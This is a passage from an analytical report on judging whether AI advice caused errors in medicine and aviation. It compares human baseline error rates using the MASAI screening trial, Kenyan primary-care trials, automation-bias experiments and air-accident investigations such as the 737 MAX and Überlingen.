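The largest trial with a real unaided group is probably MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, software gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

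*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

| | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
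| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI didn't raise the interval-cancer rate by more than 20%. The result narrowly met that criterion, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

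The control group gives investigators an unaided miss rate of about 26%, but that figure is open to question even in a trial this large. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the known total was 7.95 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.76 without. If the control group also had 7.95, two radiologists missed 37% of the cancers. The extra cancers might have surfaced after the follow-up ended, or might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure such overdiagnosis.

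Other programmes give different rates. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data in which double reading found about 70% to 72% of cancers and missed 28% to 30%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed British women for 39 months and reports that the first radiologist to read each scan found 43.7% of cancers and missed 56%. Those rates are for one reader instead of two, and a longer follow-up adds cancers that had barely started to grow at the time of the scan. An investigator could therefore cite a respectable study for an unaided miss rate anywhere from 26% to 56%.

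Error rates for the AI alone are even easier to misread. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, gives false-negative proportions of 0.02% to 0.12%, depending on the score above which a scan counts as suspicious. These proportions are small because nearly all the women screened have no cancer. If 7 women in 1,000 have cancer, a false negative in 0.12% of examinations means that the AI misses about one cancer in six.

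MASAI also compares two whole ways of working, so it can't separate the effect of the software's marks from that of removing a second radiologist. Another trial replaced a radiologist with AI, and a Korean study gave AI to radiologists who already worked alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools these two with MASAI but advises against using the pooled result, because the trials addressed different questions.

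### An AI consultant in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, the primary care tool already mentioned, runs at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. It reads what the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. In the 2025 study *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the others, it ran in the background without showing its signals. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits.

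Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. OpenAI, whose model powered the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

An unaided error rate of 35% is very high, and it depends heavily on who does the rating. When two physicians rated the same visit for diagnostic error, their agreement had a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each physician finds errors in about 32% of visits, a second physician would confirm only about half of the errors the first found. Because the raters were blinded, this disagreement probably didn't create the difference between the groups. It matters more in the investigation of a single incident, because a second expert may disagree with the first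 about whether the diagnosis was wrong.

The ratings also relied on clinicians' notes, and a tool that prompts fuller notes can make the care look better than it was. A second trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinicians and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. Experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool.

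The unadjusted failure rates give an excess fraction of 7%. But the two groups of patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of treatment failure by 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. With that estimate, the excess fraction is zero. If the adjusted estimate is right, an investigator who had only the raw counts would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

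The trial was also too small to be conclusive. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest benefit in a similar setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

Neither trial rules out harm to a particular patient. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully or partly in 77% of the 1,000 cases. If they followed bad advice as often as good advice, they fully or partly followed bad advice in about 32 of every 1,000 alerts. Independent reviewers found no causal link between the tool and any of the trial's 33 hospitalisations and deaths.

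A green signal can also be wrong. In the 2025 study, physicians found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the tool's final diagnosis signal was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. These figures seem to include visits where the signal was hidden from clinicians. Comparing visits where clinicians saw a green signal with those where it was hidden would help show whether false reassurance leads them to miss problems.

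### When the AI is wrong

In breast screening, false reassurance does seem to matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median miss rate was 29% unaided and 61% with the AI. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

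This result is compatible with MASAI. Suppose the software fails to flag 15 of every 100 cancers. Applying the NHS readers' miss rates to those 15, and making the totals match MASAI's, gives:

| | Missed without AI | Missed with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 cancers the AI doesn't flag | 4 | 9 |
| 85 cancers the AI flags | 22 | 11 |
| All 100 | 26 | 20 |

Screening improves overall, but at least 5 of the 20 remaining misses happen because of the AI.

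Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), at Ohio State University, found a similar pattern in nursing. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten historical patient cases and identify which patients were heading for an emergency. With every combination of AI predictions and explanations tested, participants did better when the AI was most correct and worse when it was most misleading. Most participants were students, so the size of the effect may not apply to experienced nurses, but the study shows why an investigator needs error rates for the cases where the AI was wrong.

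*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o, now an old model. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, and the group with faulty advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

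The trial shows that faulty advice can mislead even trained doctors, but it can't be used to calculate an excess fraction because nobody worked unaided. For example, if doctors would score 75% alone, 85% with sound advice and 70% with faulty advice, the trial would show a 15-point gap, although faulty advice would have lowered their scores only 5 points below the unaided level.

Doctors can also get bad advice from people. In another experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. If a doctor without the software would have phoned a colleague, the comparison process should include the colleague's errors.

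### How AI use can change the baseline

People's unaided error rate may change once they get used to a tool. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of patients examined without the AI (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

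With the AI on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. Whether the AI looks helpful therefore depends on when the baseline was measured. Nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma, but the table shows what these detection rates would mean if 40% did.

| | Patients with an adenoma found | Share of adenoma patients missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided, before the AI arrived | 28.4% | 29% |
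| Unaided, after the AI arrived | 22.4% | 44% |
| With the AI | 25.3% | 37% |

The AI reduces misses compared with unaided work in the same months, but the excess fraction is 21% compared with unaided work before the AI was introduced. The later baseline is the better match if an investigator suspects that the AI's output misled the doctor during one examination, and the earlier one is better if they suspect that introducing the AI made the doctors worse.

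There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mostly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they look for polyps, so the doctors may have been hurrying. The patients also differed, although the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill.

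The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. This is mildly reassuring about harm to patients, but advanced adenomas are too rare for the study to rule out a real decline in detection.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the task when a tool reliably takes over one part. They recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. Those audits would also give investigators an up-to-date baseline. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials.

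If the effect is real, it also changes how investigators should read randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in a trial's unaided group may already be used to AI, which would make the tool look better than it is. An investigator who takes an unaided rate from a trial should therefore check how much the doctors had used the tool beforehand.

### A missed cancer on an AI-cleared scan

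In another invented case, a 58-year-old woman has a screening mammogram. The software rates the scan low-risk, one radiologist reads it and agrees, and the woman gets a letter saying all is well. Fourteen months later, she finds a lump that turns out to be cancer. The investigator wants to know how likely the radiologist would have been to find the cancer without the software's rating.

The screening service's records for the past two years cover 300 cancers:

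| | Cancers | Found at screening | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI flagged the scan | 252 | 228 | 24 |
| The AI cleared the scan | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| All | 300 | 240 | 60 |

The service misses 20% of cancers, and MASAI's control group missed 26%. Given only those rates, the probability that the software caused a given miss could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. To narrow this range, the investigator looks only at scans that the AI cleared, where radiologists missed 36 of 48 cancers.

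Reviewers look at the old scans of those 36 cancers, mixed with scans of healthy women, and conclude that 16 of the cancers could not be seen at the time. The other 20, including the woman's, were visible, but radiologists missed them. AI-cleared scans contained 32 visible cancers in total, so the assisted error rate is 20 out of 32, or 63%.

The service has no unaided rate for such cancers. MASAI's 26% is too low to use here because it covers many easy cancers that the AI would have flagged. The NHS experiment is a better match, since its readers missed 29% of the cancers that the AI had missed. At that rate, the probability that the software caused the miss is at least (63 − 29)/63, or 54%.

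Using the NHS rate here assumes that:

- Cancers cleared by this software are about as hard to see as those in the NHS experiment.
- The local radiologists are about as good as the NHS readers.
- Radiologists miss about as many cancers in ordinary work as in an experiment.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because Evans and her co-authors found that radiologists missed far more cancers in ordinary work than in a test session. That suggests the true unaided rate is above 29%. But the service's 63% is close to the 61% that the NHS readers missed with AI, so the difference between the two settings may be small. Because the experiment had only ten readers, the investigator might reasonably consider any unaided rate from 20% to 45%.

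| Unaided miss rate for these cancers | Lowest possible probability that the AI made the difference |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 68% |
| 29% | 54% |
| 45% | 28% |

The assisted rate is also uncertain because it is based on 32 cancers. Sampling error alone could put it between about 45% and 77%. With an unaided rate of 29%, the result would then range from 36% to 62%.

Monotonicity is plausible for a false all-clear, so these minimum figures are probably close to the actual probability. The investigator could write that the all-clear had roughly a 30% to 70% chance of making the difference, with a central estimate of 54%. That estimate would fall to 50% if the unaided error rate were 31%, barely above the 29% found in the experiment, so the evidence is too weak to say that the all-clear probably made the difference.

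The result is different if the investigator suspects the decision to adopt the software. Before the software was adopted, two radiologists read every scan. Two radiologists who each miss 29% of these cancers would both miss between 8% (if their errors are unrelated) and 29% (if they always miss the same ones). The lowest possible probability then rises to between 54% and 87%, ignoring cases where the two disagree and the service wrongly overrules the one who was right. So the case against dropping the second radiologist is stronger than the case against the all-clear, even though the service as a whole may miss fewer cancers than before.

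Researchers could improve on these estimates by running the software on the scans from MASAI's control group. This would identify the cancers that the software would have cleared, and the trial's records already show how many of those cancers two unaided radiologists found in ordinary work.

### Reports to the FDA

An investigator in the US might also search MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's database of reports about problems with medical devices. These reports can show that the same kind of failure has happened before, and when. They can also lead the investigator to other hospitals with similar cases, or to evidence of when the manufacturer learned of a problem.

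The reports are much less useful for establishing how often an AI fails. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on about 950 AI devices that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2023, and concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. According to StarFish Medical, a medical device developer, the analysis found that most of the reports were about two devices. Failures of the other devices may have gone unreported, because a missed cancer looks much the same whether or not software was involved, and a hospital may not think to report it as a device problem.

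StarFish Medical adds that a single failure may not indicate a malfunction. If software detects 85% of cancers, as its maker promised, it will miss 15 in every 100. It takes a large number of cases to show that the software has become worse.

*Augmentation or erosion?* gives an example from outside the database. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then examined 38,455 hospitalisations and found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Individual doctors could hardly have noticed these error rates, since they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

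The reports can't establish causation either. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes reports about TruDi, a navigation system for surgeons. Two stroke victims have sued, alleging that its AI contributed to their injuries, and one claims that the product was arguably safer before it had AI. The company that now owns TruDi replies that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong. The company has an interest in saying so, but it is right about what such a report proves, since surgeons also injure patients without a navigation system. Comparing the number of reports before and after the AI was added would also require the number of operations in each period.

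Makers often have no human baseline. In the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the lead researcher of a recall study says that the "vast majority" of recalled AI devices had not undergone clinical trials. Most AI devices reach the market through a route that doesn't require clinical studies. Tools based on language models may not appear in the database. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) says that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device.

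MAUDE is still worth searching. An investigator of the missed cancer who found 12 reports about the same version of the software would have good reason to ask its maker how many scans that version had read, and how many of the scans it cleared later turned out to show cancer.

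## Aviation

Accident boards have investigated crashes involving automated advice for decades, and airlines collect data on errors even when flights end safely. Most of this experience is with rule-based systems, such as an alarm that sounds when two aircraft are on course to collide. Recommenders that learn from data are new to aviation, and regulators are still deciding how to certify them.

### AI recommendations in 2026

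The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced an AI system called SMART around Washington, D.C., on September 21, 2026, and expanded it nationwide on November 10. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, traffic and staffing, to predict congestion. According to Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026), specialists forward its scheduling recommendations to a national command centre and then to local managers, who decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

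The FAA says that SMART helped reroute 180 flights in its first seven weeks, saving them an average of ten minutes each. This figure has no human baseline, even though traffic managers also rerouted flights before SMART. Lawmakers had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation, but the FAA expanded SMART nationally after 50 days. Two weeks later, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had still received no substantive information proving that the FAA had properly validated the system, according to Ryan's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026). If the FAA had first introduced SMART at a random half of its 22 en route centres, it would now have a comparison group.

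On November 13, the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours because of a communications failure, which officials blamed on overloaded switches and routers. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the SMART AI system could not have played a part because it has no connection to the systems controllers use (Ryan, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). Showing that two systems aren't connected is a good way to rule one out as a cause without needing an error rate, though an investigator would also check whether SMART's data passed through the overloaded equipment.

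The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) classifies AI that supports a person's analysis or decisions as Level 1. Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human involvement in real time. EASA proposed general standards for the first two levels in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not responded to them, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the standards to particular parts of aviation. Developers are already demonstrating cockpit aids, including one that helps crews compare options. In the US, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a government research report, describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning for aircraft with confidence.

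Aviation's methods of investigation transfer to AI better than its error rates do. A rule-based alarm follows a written specification, so investigators can usually establish whether it worked as designed. EASA points out that a machine-learning system's behaviour depends on its training data and may be sensitive to a new operating context or a model update. Pilots also practise responding to standard alarms in simulators, so their responses to those alarms are weak evidence of how they would treat a paragraph of advice from a language model. Flight recorders store collision-avoidance advisories, but they would not capture an AI's advice on a pilot's tablet unless someone arranged for it.

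### How an accident board works

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which sets the international rules for investigating accidents. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents. Investigation boards don't apportion blame or liability, which courts can do separately.

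The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and its investigation board writes the report. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based, may each appoint a representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. These advisers help with the evidence and often know the aircraft best, but their employers have an interest in the findings. A country that disagrees with the draft report can ask the board to attach its comments.

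Much of the evidence comes from two recorders. One stores the aircraft's movements, control inputs and many of its warnings, usually for at least the last 25 hours of operation. The other stores cockpit sound for the last two hours on many older airliners and 25 hours on newer ones. Investigators can often tell from the recordings what a crew believed before an alarm sounded, the kind of information that the investigator of the missed clot could not easily get.

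Accident investigation boards list contributing factors. Under Annex 13, a factor qualifies if it made the accident more likely or more severe, so a board can name one without knowing the size of its effect. The factors are not shares of a total. Indonesia's final report on the first Boeing 737 MAX crash lists nine in chronological order and states that the order does not reflect their importance. If a board finds that a system relied on a single faulty sensor, it can recommend a second sensor without knowing what percentage of crews would have coped with the fault.

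Boards need a human baseline, or something like one, when they judge a crew's actions. Naming a pilot's response as a contributing factor implies that a better response was realistic, and hindsight can distort that judgement. Investigators can counter this by looking at how other crews responded in the same situation. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, French investigators studied earlier flights on which airspeed readings had failed in a similar way. Those crews had often not applied the expected procedure either, although they landed safely. This was a reason to change the training and the cockpit displays rather than treat the response as peculiar to one crew.

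### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On both flights the sensor was wrong. MCAS moved the stabiliser itself, so it was automation rather than decision support, but the accidents are relevant because its safety case depended on what people would do when it went wrong.

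The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations because an American company had designed and built the aircraft. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls and would follow the procedures they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance.

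Boeing ran simulator tests, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. The test pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The tests therefore measured how pilots responded to an easier problem than the one the accident crews faced. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

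The NTSB compared the assumptions with three flights, because the Indonesian aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight with a different crew:

| Flight | How the crew responded | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lion Air, the day before the crash | Countered several nose-down inputs, then cut power to the stabiliser motor, restored it, and cut it again when the problem returned | Landed safely |
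| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 inputs over six minutes, but not the last few fully | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Apparently cut the power while the aircraft was still out of trim, then restored it, and MCAS activated again | Crashed |

None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate an error rate, but enough to rule out a very low one. If only one crew in 1,000 would fail to cope, two crashes would suggest that the fault had happened on about 2,000 flights, and it is very unlikely that nearly all of those went unnoticed.

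The assumed rate of human error matters because designers multiply it by the rate of equipment failure. If a sensor fault happens once in a million flights (an invented figure) and one crew in 1,000 can't cope with it, it causes a crash once in a billion flights. If half of all crews can't cope, it causes one every two million flights. According to a joint FAA and industry study cited by the NTSB, no method existed in 2002 for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, and recommended that the FAA develop tools for checking assumptions about human error and then require their use.

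Investigators could show that MCAS was a but-for cause without a human baseline. Without MCAS, the bad sensor would still have set off the alerts, but nothing would have repeatedly pushed the nose down. The baseline matters for the separate claim that a competent crew would have saved the aircraft. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, concentrated on MCAS. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but objected that the report gave too little attention to the crew's performance, and published its comments separately. Both could be right, since the software and the crew's response to it can each be a but-for cause. How much to expect of the crew remains hard to settle, because nobody had measured how ordinary crews handle that fault with all its alerts.

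### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had TCAS, a rule-based system that detects other aircraft and, if a collision is imminent, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

According to the German board's 2004 report, both aircraft were at 36,000 feet when a controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a climb command to the Russian crew and a descend command to the DHL crew, who obeyed. A Russian co-pilot pointed out the climb command, but the controller repeated his instruction and the Russian crew kept descending. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, 36 seconds after the TCAS commands.

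At first sight, this is a case of people ignoring a correct output. The comparison process makes it more complicated:

| Comparison | Russian aircraft | DHL aircraft | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | Obeys the controller and descends | Obeys TCAS and descends | Collision |
| Both crews obey TCAS | Climbs | Descends | They miss |
| Neither aircraft has TCAS | Obeys the controller and descends | Stays level | They miss by about 1,000 feet |

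Without TCAS, the planes probably would not have collided, so its correct advice to the DHL crew was a but-for cause of the collision. The planes probably also would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS, so the Russian crew's decision to disobey it was a but-for cause too. Withdrawing TCAS would be a bad response because it prevents other collisions, but the accident shows that good advice can be dangerous if only some people follow it. AI recommenders that advise several people at once could create the same danger.

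The board named the controller's late reaction and the Russian crew's descent against the TCAS advice as immediate causes. It also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Swiss air traffic company had tolerated having only one controller on duty at night. The Russian crew's own manual gave great weight to controllers' instructions and described TCAS as an additional aid. A Japanese crew had made the same choice in January 2001, and the resulting near-collision injured about 100 people. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that the rules were at fault as well as the crew. ICAO later made clear that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise.

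Kuchar and Drumm (2007) describe radar data from around Boston on how pilots responded to TCAS advisories to climb during ordinary flights. In 13% of cases, pilots responded as quickly and strongly as the system's designers had assumed. In 63% they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they moved the opposite way. The 24% is not an error rate, because some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the advice unnecessary. The data are also about 20 years old. Even so, anyone who assumes that people always follow a recommender will overestimate its benefit.

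### Errors on flights that end safely

Airlines have three main ways of observing errors that don't cause accidents. In a line operations safety audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit during normal flights. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the method with airlines in the 1990s, and ICAO published a manual for it in 2002. A typical audit works like this:

1. Management and the pilots' representatives agree to run the audit and promise not to punish anyone for what observers see.
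2. The airline selects observers whom pilots trust, and trains them to classify errors in the same way.
3. The observer asks the crew for permission, which they can refuse, and watches without intervening.
4. After the flight, the observer writes an account of each threat (such as bad weather), each error, how the crew dealt with it and what happened next. The form doesn't identify the crew.
5. Analysts and airline representatives check the records against the airline's procedures and remove anything that wasn't an error.
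6. The airline chooses what to improve, tells its pilots the results and repeats the audit a few years later.

Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, report that crews made about three errors per flight and that about 80% of flights had at least one. Roughly a quarter of the errors led to another error or to an "undesired aircraft state", such as flying too fast or turning onto the wrong taxiway. An older set of audits, which Helmreich (2000) describes in *On Error Management*, shows how much depends on the type of error:

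| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of these that led to an undesired state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberately breaking a rule | 54% | 2% |
| Slip in following a procedure | 29% | 23% |
| Communication | 6% | 11% |
| Lack of skill or knowledge | 5% | 69% |
| Poor decision | 6% | 43% |

Software that stopped all deliberate rule-breaking would prevent more than half of the errors but only about 7% of the undesired states. Software that eliminated all poor decisions and errors of skill would prevent only 11% of the errors but about 42% of the undesired states.

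Even an undesired state seldom leads to an accident, because the other pilot, a controller or an alarm usually catches the problem, or there is nothing to hit. Suppose crews set the wrong altitude on one flight in 200, everyone else misses the error one time in 100, and another aircraft is in the way one time in 500. A collision course then occurs once in 10 million flights. A new tool might halve the number of wrong settings but make people check less carefully, so they miss 4 in 100 instead of 1. An audit that counted only wrong settings would show a 50% improvement, although the risk of a collision course had doubled. An investigator therefore needs both the rate at which people make the error and the rate at which they fail to catch it.

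Crews may also fly more carefully during an audit because an observer is behind them, despite the promise of no punishment. The pilots use autopilots and alarms, so the audits don't measure unaided human error. This reliance on automation is less of a problem for an airline about to introduce an AI recommender, because the right comparison is usually the same cockpit without the new tool, and an audit beforehand would supply that baseline.

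Flight data monitoring covers far more flights. Airlines routinely download data from their aircraft and use software to find events such as a steep descent or a late landing. The Flight Safety Foundation's 2017 study of aborted landings found that about 3% to 4% of approaches were unstable, for example because the aircraft was too fast or too high near the runway. Crews are supposed to abandon such approaches, but in about 97% of cases they landed anyway, nearly always safely. Monitoring provides the total number of flights needed to calculate a rate, but the data show what the aircraft did and not why, so a late descent may be a pilot's mistake or a controller's request.

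Confidential reports can explain why an error happened. Since 1976, NASA has run a system where US pilots, controllers and others can report problems, with some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. A pilot might write that she entered the wrong runway because the software had suggested it. Like reports to the FDA about medical devices, these reports can't show how often an error happens.

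### A flight simulation with and without an automated aid

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports one of the few early experiments with an unaided group. It is now mainly of historical interest because the participants were students and the aid was a simple scripted program. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task in which they had to track a target and respond to gauge readings. Half also had an automated aid that told them when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told participants that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong.

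On six occasions the aid failed to mention an event. Participants with the aid missed about 41% of these events, and the unaided group missed about 3%. The excess fraction is (41 − 3)/41, or 93%, so at least that share of the aided group's misses would probably not have happened without the aid. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and participants followed it about 65% of the time although the gauges contradicted it. The unaided group got no instructions, so its results don't measure how often people would have taken the same wrong action by chance.

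The 93% applies only to events that the aid fails to flag. If unaided people missed 3% of all events, and aided people missed 41% of unflagged events but no flagged ones, the aid would reduce total misses as long as it left fewer than about 7% of events unflagged (3/41).

Later work mostly supports the basic finding, but the size of the effect varies. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had already tested airline pilots in a simulator, though without an unaided group for comparison. All the pilots who received a false automated warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, and many later remembered confirming signs that had not been there. A follow-up in 2000 found that two-person student crews did no better than individuals. In 2008, however, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that only about a fifth of participants in a simulated process-control task followed an aid's wrong diagnosis. They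 also found that experiencing the aid's failures in training made people check it more thoroughly.

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue that a missed event alone doesn't prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch should look less often at whatever rarely fails, and will sometimes miss a failure even with the best possible strategy. This seems right about whether the operator is at fault, but it doesn't weaken the finding that the aid caused the misses, because the unaided group caught nearly all of the same events.

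### Does human error cause 70% to 80% of accidents?

People in aviation often say that human error causes 70% to 80% of accidents. The figure is plausible as a rough description of what accident reports contain, and the 2002 study of aircraft certification also called human performance the dominant factor in accidents. A vendor might cite the figure to argue that its software could hardly do worse than a person, but the figure doesn't measure how often people make errors, let alone how often they make them when working unaided.

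Like CNA's figure for misidentification in Afghanistan, the percentage is a share of harmful events, not of decisions, and it can rise simply because other causes become rarer. Suppose airlines have one accident per million flights, close to the recent worldwide rate, and human error contributes to 80% of them. If crews make three errors per flight, they make 3 million errors for every 0.8 accidents involving human error, so about one error in 4 million contributes to an accident. An investigator who used 80% as the unaided error rate would get a lower limit of zero on the probability of necessity for almost any tool, even a very bad one.

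The percentage also depends on what counts as human error. The NTSB quotes an FAA handbook that defines "pilot error" as any action or decision by the pilot that caused or contributed to an accident. Under that definition, an accident can count as pilot error even if it would not have happened without a faulty design. Some versions of the figure also include mistakes by mechanics, controllers and managers.

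The 80% figure also leaves out the accidents that people prevent, so it doesn't show how many accidents would disappear if software replaced people. For example, it doesn't count the Lion Air flight that landed safely the day before the first 737 MAX crash. Suppose that in 10 million flights, human error contributes to 8 accidents and equipment failures alone cause 2, while crews save another 40 flights after equipment fails. Replacing the crews with software that made no such errors but couldn't handle the failures would prevent 8 accidents and add 40.

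## Writing the finding when the human error rate is unknown

Investigators usually have no measured error rate for people working without the AI when they write a finding. Sometimes they can only conclude that nobody can tell what difference the AI made, but the evidence often supports a more specific finding.

### Five possible findings

| Finding | Evidence it needs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
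| The AI's output was not in the causal chain | Records showing that the output never reached the person who decided, or arrived too late | SMART and the US ground stop in November 2026, if the FAA is right that the systems aren't connected |
| The output was present, with unknown effect | Records showing that the person had the output before deciding, but little evidence of what they would have done otherwise | Maven's recommendation of the school in Minab, on the public record so far |
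| The output was a contributing factor | Evidence that output of this kind makes this error more likely | The software's all-clear for the woman whose cancer the radiologist missed |
| The output was probably a but-for cause | An unaided error rate that is credibly below the break-even value | A gauge reading that a student missed in the flight simulation because the aid hadn't flagged it |
| The output was a but-for cause, on case evidence alone | Records or reruns that leave no other realistic explanation | MCAS on the two 737 MAX flights |

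"Unknown effect" means that the evidence does not show how much the AI's output affected the incident. The output may have been decisive or irrelevant. A finding of "contributing factor" requires evidence that the output contributed, though investigators may be tempted to use it because it sounds more informative.

One incident can also need several findings. For example, the investigator might conclude that the effect of a wrong rating is unknown, but that the staffing cut introduced with the software was probably a but-for cause.

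### A model finding

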